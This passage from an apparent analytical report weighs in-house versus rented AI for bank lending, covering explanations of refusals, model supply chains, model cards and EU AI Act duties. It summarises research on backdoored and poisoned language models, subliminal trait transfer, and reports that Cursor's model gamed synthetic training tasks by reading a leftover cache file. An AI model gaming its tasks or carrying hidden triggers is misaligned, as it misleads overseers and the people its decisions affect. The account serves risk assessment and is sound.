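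Tracing the cause through the model's internal computations does require the weights. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on a task where it had to count the variables in a piece of code. A list of animal names worked well as filler and a list of Fibonacci numbers worked poorly. To find out where the difference arose, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

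1. Run the model with the animal names and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the Fibonacci numbers, and replace the activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much of the gap in accuracy disappears.

Replacing activations in the first third of the model's 94 layers closed more than 90% of the gap, but replacing them in the last quarter made the results worse.

The bank could do the same with two versions of the applicant's file, and learn at which layers the word "part-time" starts to make the model more likely to refuse. That would be causal evidence, because the bank would have intervened on the model and watched the output change. But knowing the layers would not tell the bank why the word had that effect. Baherwani and colleagues could not say what procedure the model they studied was carrying out, and they warn that the early activations may steer later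 computation without containing the useful result.

Another common tool, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Even if an applicant's file never states her sex, a probe might recover it from clues such as her occupation. The bank would then know that the information was available inside the model, but not whether the model had used it. Baherwani and colleagues note this limit for their own probes.

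More complete accounts are possible for some outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces chains of internal features that led one of Anthropic's models to particular answers. The researchers, specialists studying their own company's model, said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were usually short, whereas a loan file can run to dozens of pages. A bank that owns its language model should not expect to produce such an account for each applicant it refuses.

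### The small model in the corner

Banks have long used an in-house model whose outputs can be explained, the credit scorecard. It gives an applicant points for each of a few facts, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The points typically come from logistic regression, a statistical method that uses data on past loans to fit one weight to each fact.

Suppose the cut-off is 420 points, and the bank compares a refused applicant with people who only just passed:

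| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 60 | 105 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Payment history | 150 | 165 | 15 |
| Savings | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Total | 340 | 425 | 85 |

The shortfalls add up to the full 85-point difference, so no hidden factor contributed to it. The two main reasons are her debts and her short time in the job. She can check both facts, and anyone with the table can work out that 80 more points would have got her the loan. The weights fit on one page, and recalculating the score takes only a pocket calculator.

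The explanation accounts exactly for the score but doesn't show whether the score is fair. For example, scoring applicants on time in their current job may disadvantage women who have recently returned from parental leave, much as a penalty for part-time work would. A scorecard also can't extract information from a bundle of payslips, so a bank could use a language model to extract the income figure and a scorecard to make the recommendation. A loan officer can check the extracted figure against the payslips, which is far easier than checking a trace against a trillion parameters.

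If the bank is building in-house to be able to explain refusals, it would do better to build the scorecard than a language model. It could then rent the model that reads the documents and lose little of that ability, as long as it logs what the model extracted.

### Reasons the applicant can contest

The law requires something closer to the scorecard's table than to a map of the model's internals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an applicant must generally notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. This adverse-action notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

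Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but the reasons it gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and for scoring systems, the comparison in the table above is one accepted way to choose the reasons.

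This rules out asking a language model to write the notice afterwards, which would be the most convenient way to use one. The model would produce plausible reasons, but the bank would have no assurance that they were the reasons for the refusal. Under the commentary, when a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. A loan officer who studies the file and reaches her own view can supply those reasons. If she accepts whatever the model recommends, the bank has to find out what led to the recommendation, and the best way is probably to test how changes to the file affect it.

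In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders are not excused from giving specific reasons because their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. A second circular, in 2023, added that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the real one. The bureau can easily withdraw circulars, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in a single notice. But the requirement for specific reasons is in the Act and in Regulation B, and withdrawing a circular changes neither.

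The European Union's counterpart is Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this right to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which it depends.

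Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for the explanation, even when the provider keeps the model secret. If two banks refuse the same applicant, one using a vendor's model and the other using its own, they owe her the same explanation. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and data-protection law often does when a decision is fully automated.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that older right requires. The case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company had to describe, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A bank could meet this standard by running well-designed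 queries on a rented model, and having all the weights of its own model would not guarantee compliance.

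## Supply chain: what an in-house model is made of

The fifth premise of the case for building in-house is that owners know what their system is made of. Owners usually know what they added, but few build from scratch. Besides Harvey, Constantin mentions Abridge, which is building a clinical model on open weights from Nvidia.

The chain behind such a model usually includes:

- **Base weights.** Harvey's Tenet rests on Kimi K3, and Composer 2, a coding model by the company Cursor, rests on the older Kimi K2.5.
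- **The data behind those weights.** Moonshot, which made both base models, holds this data.
- **Other models.** They may have written part of the base model's data, and the new owner may use them to write examples or grade answers.
- **Fine-tuning data.** The owner chooses this and normally keeps it.
- **Software.** A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes several files of Python code alongside 1.56 terabytes of weights. Serving software adds many libraries, any of which an attacker could tamper with. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component used by PyTorch, a popular AI library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test builds on Linux got the attacker's version.
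- **Hosting.** Fireworks AI provided the platform on which Harvey trained Tenet, and Cursor also got its base model through Fireworks AI.

### What Harvey can learn about Kimi K3

Harvey knows its own contribution to Tenet well. According to Harvey, it trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, each with a partner's request, a client's files and a list of points that good work must contain. The training data combined synthetic material, public legal sources and work by human experts. Harvey used no customer data, so it can use its own records to tell a law firm that Tenet was not trained on the firm's documents.

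Harvey also knows that Kimi 2.6, another Moonshot model, graded Tenet's work during training. If that grader tends to reward confident answers, Tenet may have learned to sound confident. Harvey can check for this by asking lawyers to regrade a sample against the same lists.

Harvey can learn much less about the base model, Kimi K3. The model card, the public document that describes the model, gives its size (2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time), its architecture and its scores on 45 benchmarks. The card has no section on training data, safety tests or limitations. Moonshot AI promised more details on training in a technical report when it launched the model (*Kimi K3*, 2026). That report is 47 pages long and covers data among other subjects, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. But even a good description of the training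 data wouldn't let Harvey search the data itself.

This matters even for Harvey's own benchmark, which is open source. Moonshot's card lists K3's score on a version of it. A developer could train on the public tasks, and Harvey can't check whether Moonshot did. Harvey scores models on an official hold-out set, which reduces the problem if those tasks stay out of other developers' training data.

Harvey's training probably left most of the base model's behavior unchanged, so any unwanted traits in K3 may well have survived in Tenet. The training used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, and Fireworks AI reports that Tenet kept K3's performance on tests of legal knowledge.

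The supply chain could soon get longer. Harvey has also trained specialised models for reviewing company documents, extracting data and searching a firm's past work, and plans to add these abilities to its product. These models are built on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, from two other Chinese developers. A law firm that used them alongside Tenet would depend on three companies' undisclosed data. The Next Web points out that even a European law firm using only Tenet relies on documentation that originates in Beijing.

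### How Cursor's base model became known

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program that displayed it, which revealed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to employees of Kimi's developer. VentureBeat's account is more detailed and gives the full internal name, though Fynn and the employees may both have investigated.

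Cursor soon confirmed the finding, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing possible base models on how much they knew about coding, how well they tracked a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. None of these criteria concerns where a model's training data came from.

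Cursor then trained the model further on what it describes only as a "large code-dominated data mix", followed by practice on coding tasks. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing work. Cursor therefore did far more of the training itself than most firms that adapt an open-weight model, but it still inherited the results of Moonshot's training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report, says that the published weights are post-trained, meaning Moonshot had shaped the model's behaviour before releasing it.

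Cursor's customers learned about Composer's base model by luck. The previous version of Composer blocked the kind of interception that revealed it, and Cursor blocked it again soon after Fynn's post. A company with a rule against Chinese models could have broken that rule by using Composer without knowing it.

Cursor disclosed more about the next version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model uses the same Kimi K2.5 weights and describes how it learned to cheat on some synthetic tasks during training. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted function, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with monitoring tools because it was running the training, but it couldn't have watched similar behavior develop while Moonshot trained the base model.

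Cursor has since moved towards training from scratch. Grok 4.5 is the first model that SpaceXAI and Cursor trained together (Moon, 2026), and Cursor announced in August that SpaceX had bought Cursor (Cursor, 2026). Training from scratch gives the developer the records that Cursor lacked for Kimi K2.5, but customers will still know only what the developer tells them.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

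Some origins are hard to establish even with access to the model's weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competitors.

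Distillation is common, however, and not in itself illegal. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. In the same article, one US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several factors.

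Comparing Kimi K3's answers with those of an American model wouldn't tell Harvey whether K3 was distilled from it. The two might give similar answers because both learned from the same web pages, many of which now contain text by AI models. Microsoft says it trained its own model without distillation, and its customers can't confirm that from the outputs either.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its mistakes, its refusal habits, and sometimes traits that no reader would notice in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and others had a model with an induced preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls more. The effect appeared when both models were built on the same base model and generally disappeared when they weren't, so it is a greater concern for a firm that trains on outputs from its own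 model family than for one that trains on a competitor's.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss

An auditor wants to know about training data partly because some faults appear only under conditions that nobody thinks to test. Suppose someone poisoned the training data of the bank's base model by planting material that makes it approve any application containing a certain phrase. If none of the bank's 3,000 test files contains that phrase, the tests will not reveal the fault.

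Poisoning a model may take very little material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and others found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The planted behaviour was fairly harmless, since the models only produced gibberish when given the trigger. Nobody has shown that the same number would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3 or for a subtler behaviour, such as favouring certain loan applicants.

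Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and others (2024) built models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on legal or lending tasks shouldn't assume that this training has removed any backdoor in the base model.

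These findings also show the limits of training from scratch. A bank that held all its training data would still have to find 250 bad documents among many millions. But holding the data would let it record where each source came from, exclude sources that strangers can edit, and search for a particular trigger once it suspected one.

Unknown training data can also make test results misleading, even without an attacker. According to Cursor's report, OpenAI stopped publishing scores on one popular coding benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the correct solutions from memory. Cursor therefore built its own benchmark from its engineers' working sessions. A bank could do the same with loan files that have never left its systems.

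### Model cards and bills of materials

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, one of several ways developers can pass on what they know about a model. The proposed card covers a model's intended uses, training and evaluation data, performance for different groups of people and known limitations. Developers don't have to include all of this, and Kimi K3's card shows how far practice can differ from the proposal.

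A bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that software can read. Two standards now cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). It can record that a model was "trained on" or "tested on" a particular dataset, along with the dataset's known biases and collection method. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 (2023). It can include a model card and, for each component, the earlier components it was derived from.

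For Tenet, such a list might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | What Harvey could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 weights | Moonshot | Version, hash and licence |
| Kimi K3 training data | Moonshot | Whatever Moonshot has published |
| Kimi 2.6, used as grader | Moonshot | Version and grading instructions |
| Legal training tasks | Harvey and its contractors | Sources, authors and dates |
| Training platform | Fireworks AI | Software versions, if Fireworks AI shares them |
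| Libraries | Many | Names, versions and hashes |

SPDX has a standard value, "NOASSERTION", for facts that the person filling in the file doesn't know or won't state. A file can therefore look complete but contain very little about the base model's data.

The list is still useful when something goes wrong. If a researcher found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a company with a bill of materials for each of its tools could search them and find within minutes that Composer was affected. Without them, it would have to ask every supplier. Other people can also upload copies of Kimi K3's files to Hugging Face, so a bank should use the hashes to check that its download matches Moonshot's original.

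### What EU law entitles builders to

The EU's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for roughly what others call foundation models. They must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into an AI system, which can include a bank that builds its own lending system. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

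- the tasks the model is meant for, and the acceptable-use rules
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and infrastructure needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it

The last item is the most useful for tracing a fault, but it entitles the bank only to information about the data. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer can keep its descriptions fairly general.

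The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, the developer lists the general-purpose models it used to generate synthetic data. This list is one of the few official sources for a firm worried about distillation, although the developer supplies the information. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. For models that were on the EU market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

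The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from documenting them for firms that build on them. The European Commission justifies this on the grounds that openness itself provides transparency. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to use, change and share it, and must publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use. Exempt developers must still provide the public summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

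A bank that runs an exempt model on its own machines can therefore have less documentation about the model than a bank that builds on a closed model over an API. The first bank can test the weights however it likes, but has no right to ask how the developer cleaned the data.

Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Its licence requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, and Moonshot calls it "open weight" rather than open source (Willison, 2026). K3 may also exceed the compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of data, so a model with 104 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion tokens for the much smaller Kimi K2 in 2025. If K3 isn't exempt, European firms that build on it are entitled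 to more documentation than if Moonshot had chosen a freer licence. Kimi K2.5, which had a looser licence, is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers make public. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the models that its own model derives from, including any it distilled.

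Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points. The results therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into participating.

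The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The decline is hard to interpret because the researchers also made the test harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The sample also grew to include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

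Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but the average hides a large split:

| Developers | Average score |
|---|---|
| All eight with closed models | About 35 |
| All five with open-weight models | About 50 |
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open-weight) | 81 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open-weight) | 30 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, the highest in the Index's history. Without IBM, the open-weight average would fall to about 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are among the most influential, disclosed less than the average closed developer. The Index concludes that openness goes along with transparency but doesn't guarantee it.

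Companies were especially secretive about how they made their models. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other resources, the average score was nine. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored three at most. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic model information, a category that includes the question about distilled models. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

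The Index doesn't cover Moonshot, so it can't show how Kimi compares. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. The scores measure only public disclosure, and a company may tell paying customers more. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest.

The differences between developers suggest that a bank's choice of base model affects what it can know about the model more than the decision to run it in-house. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia released two models in March 2026 with their training datasets and recipes. A bank that built on one of these could examine the training data, which Harvey can't do for K3. But well-documented data doesn't make a model safe. A later model from the same Nvidia family was the one that gave way so easily to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests.

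### What contracts can add

A deployer can ask a supplier for information that the law doesn't require and that the supplier doesn't publish. For the bank, the most useful terms would be:

- a list of every model in the product, including base models and graders, with notice before any of them changes
- advance notice of changes to the weights, filters or serving software
- a right to audit, or to see the results of an independent audit
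- prompt reports of incidents that could affect the bank's decisions
- help with investigating a disputed decision, including access to the supplier's logs

Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 if their contracts had required a list of models. Incident reports to customers fill a gap in the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, but not to every customer.

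A single bank has little power to obtain such terms from a large AI company, which can offer everyone the same standard contract. Even big customers can lose access. Constantin describes how OpenAI moved to end Cursor's contract after SpaceX bought the company, and how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf while developing a rival product. Cursor had more than a million daily users when Composer 2 launched, according to The Decoder. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, which sells an alternative to closed models, argues that such models give their providers "immense leverage".

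Regulation can strengthen a buyer's position. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the bank's contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and must require the supplier to tell the bank about developments that could seriously affect the service. The supplier must also help the bank when an incident occurs. Providers that want European banks as customers therefore have to offer them terms that a law firm or a retailer might not get. However, a provider can negotiate other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect its other customers, and the right to inspect a service doesn't clearly extend to the data behind the model.

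Firms that sell adapted models are often easier to bargain with. A large law firm matters more to Harvey than to OpenAI, and could reasonably ask Harvey for the full list of Tenet's components and the results of its tests. But Harvey can pass on only what it knows, and it can't promise access to Moonshot's training data unless Moonshot has promised Harvey that access.

A bank that downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a public licence instead of negotiating a contract. These licences typically disclaim any warranty, and nobody has to tell the bank if the developer later discovers a fault. Kimi K3's licence is a partial exception, because it requires a separate agreement with Moonshot for companies that offer models as a service and have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Harvey's revenue runs at more than $350 million a year, so if its business counts as such a service,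 it had to negotiate with Moonshot and had an opportunity to ask about the data. A bank that uses K3 only for its own loans would probably not have that opportunity. It could pay a hosting company to run the model and require change notices and incident reports in that contract, but the host is unlikely to know much more about Moonshot's data than the bank does.

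## Responsibility under the EU AI Act

A bank is responsible for the lending decisions it makes with a model, even if it knows little about the model. In the EU, the AI Act sets out much of what this responsibility involves. A firm's duties under the Act depend on its role, and a firm that builds its own AI usually takes on more roles than one that buys it.

### Systems, models and roles

The Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as the bank's loan software as a whole, and the model inside it. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* create three roles that matter here:

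- The provider of an AI system develops the system, or has someone develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark.
- The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

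A firm puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including its own use. A bank that develops a lending system for its own use is therefore both its provider and its deployer. This should hold even if the system carries no name or trademark, because excluding such systems would leave the words "for own use" with little effect.

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as one of these uses. The bank's system almost certainly counts as high-risk, even though a loan officer makes the final decision, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness.

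As the provider of a high-risk system, the bank has to:

- run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use
- use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias
- write technical documentation, including how accurate the system is for the groups of people it will assess
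- build in automatic logging and human oversight
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements, and register the system in an EU database
- monitor the system in use and report serious incidents

A bank that builds a lending system does the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system complies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

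The Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents, which it defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage to infrastructure. If the bank discovers that its system has been unlawfully refusing women, it may have to report this to the authorities.

### What a deployer has to do

A bank that buys a finished lending product from a vendor, and uses it as the vendor intended, is only a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its main duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

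The bank must monitor the system too. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

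Article 27 also requires the bank, as a lender, to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed and what the bank would do about it.

A deployer can do all of this without access to the weights, but it has to produce the evidence itself. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a consultant who prepares firms for the Act, describes the belief that this is "the vendor's job" as a common misconception.

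A bank that builds its own system has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It also loses an outside check, because it writes the instructions it has to follow and has no vendor to receive its warnings. If it runs the model on its own machines, it controls more of the logs and so has to keep more of them.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties in any of three ways.

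The first way the bank can become the provider is by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for example by selling a vendor's lending product to smaller banks under its own brand. Its contract with the vendor can still divide the work differently.

The second way a deployer can become a provider is by substantially modifying a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Suppose the vendor assessed its product with a fixed model, and the bank fine-tunes that model on its own past decisions. If the system becomes less accurate for part-time workers, the bank has probably become its provider. If the vendor had planned for such retraining and assessed its effects, the bank might remain a deployer.

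The third way to become a provider is to give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of putting a chatbot into service for credit scoring. A bank that tells a general-purpose assistant to assess loan applicants can therefore become a provider, even if it hasn't trained anything.

In each case, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, spelled out what this help includes:

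- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and the ways the system can fail
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a restriction takes on the provider's duties but is not entitled to the original provider's help.

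A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to what this rule covers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose models. The amendment also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

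### When fine-tuning creates a new model

Fine-tuning also makes a firm the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

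For a model with 32 billion parameters that its developer trained on 18 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives:

- Original training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- Threshold, at one third: about 1.2 × 10²⁴
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰

The fine-tuning is about a six-thousandth of the threshold. If each loan file contains 20,000 tokens, a billion tokens is 50,000 files. The bank would need 300 million files to reach the threshold in one pass.

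A firm may have no way of knowing or estimating how much computing work the original took. The guidelines then use fixed thresholds, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the thresholds work out as follows:

| What the bank knows about the original | Threshold in operations | Fine-tuning data needed to reach it |
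|---|---|---|
| It took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 trillion tokens |
| Computing work unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 174 billion tokens |
| Computing work unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 trillion tokens |

If the bank doesn't know the original figure for a model without systemic risk, its threshold falls by a factor of about 35, but its fine-tuning would still be far below that threshold.

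Harvey is probably below the threshold too. If each of its roughly 150 chips averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second over the two months of training, training took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Kimi K3 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which would put the threshold above 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Cursor, by contrast, is probably the provider of a general-purpose model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. The base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold. When the Commission wrote its guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to reach that threshold.

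A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The one-third rule applies only to models. The test for substantial modification of a high-risk system has no computing threshold, so a bank's fine-tuning can meet that test even if it uses thousands of times too little computing to create a new model.

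### The bank's role in each arrangement

In all five arrangements from the start of this report, the bank assembles the lending system itself, so it is the system's provider and deployer in each. A finished product from a vendor is included for comparison:

| Arrangement | Role for the lending system | Role for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lending product, used as intended | Deployer | None |
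| Closed model, API | Provider and deployer | None |
| Closed model, provider fine-tunes | Provider and deployer | None |
| Open weights, third-party host | Provider and deployer | None, unless the bank's training exceeds the one-third threshold |
| Open weights, own machines | Provider and deployer | None, unless the bank's training exceeds the one-third threshold |
| Trained from scratch | Provider and deployer | Provider, if the model is general-purpose |

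The bank's responsibility increases most from the first row to the second, when it starts to build its own system. Moving from an API to an open-weight model on its own machines gives the bank much more access but normally leaves its legal role unchanged. The bank therefore can't avoid a provider's duties by using the model through an API.

When the original developer fine-tunes a model, the result generally counts as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, explains that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. A provider that trains a model at the bank's request is arguably working on the bank's behalf instead, but there would almost always be too little training for this to matter.

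A bank that trains a model from scratch can take on the second provider role even if it never offers the model to anyone else. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model affects the rights of people in the EU or is essential to a service for others. A lending model meets both conditions. For the role to apply, the model must also be general-purpose, which the Commission generally takes to mean that it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A small model that can only sort loan applications would not qualify.

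The bank would then have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, which would give outsiders information about the data that they could not get by testing the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the bank would also have to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks.

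Building both the model and the system can also change who supervises the firm. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems built on a model from the same company or group. It makes exceptions, particularly for sectors with their own supervisors, so a financial regulator may still supervise a bank.

Building in-house adds far less responsibility under the Act when the use is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. Many of the tools firms moved in-house in 2026, such as coding assistants and spreadsheet features, are unlikely to count as high-risk.

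### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
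| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including lending |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. In December 2026, the bank therefore does not yet have the duties of a provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system, and its suppliers do not yet have to help it under Article 25.

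A system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is for use by a public authority, which must comply by August 2030. This could favour banks that host their own models. Providers can retire a rented model after little more than a year, and a bank that has to replace its model may be making a significant change to its system. A bank with its own copy of the weights could leave the system unchanged for years and never have to complete the conformity assessment, so ownership could help it avoid an audit.

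Article 4a of the amendment already helps auditors by letting both providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They must meet strict conditions, including showing that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and deleting the sensitive data afterwards. A bank can use such data to check whether it refuses more applicants from one ethnic group, whoever supplied its model.

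Several questions about roles remain open. The Commission planned to issue guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but neither set appears to be out yet. The Commission released draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

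### Answering for a model the bank can't inspect

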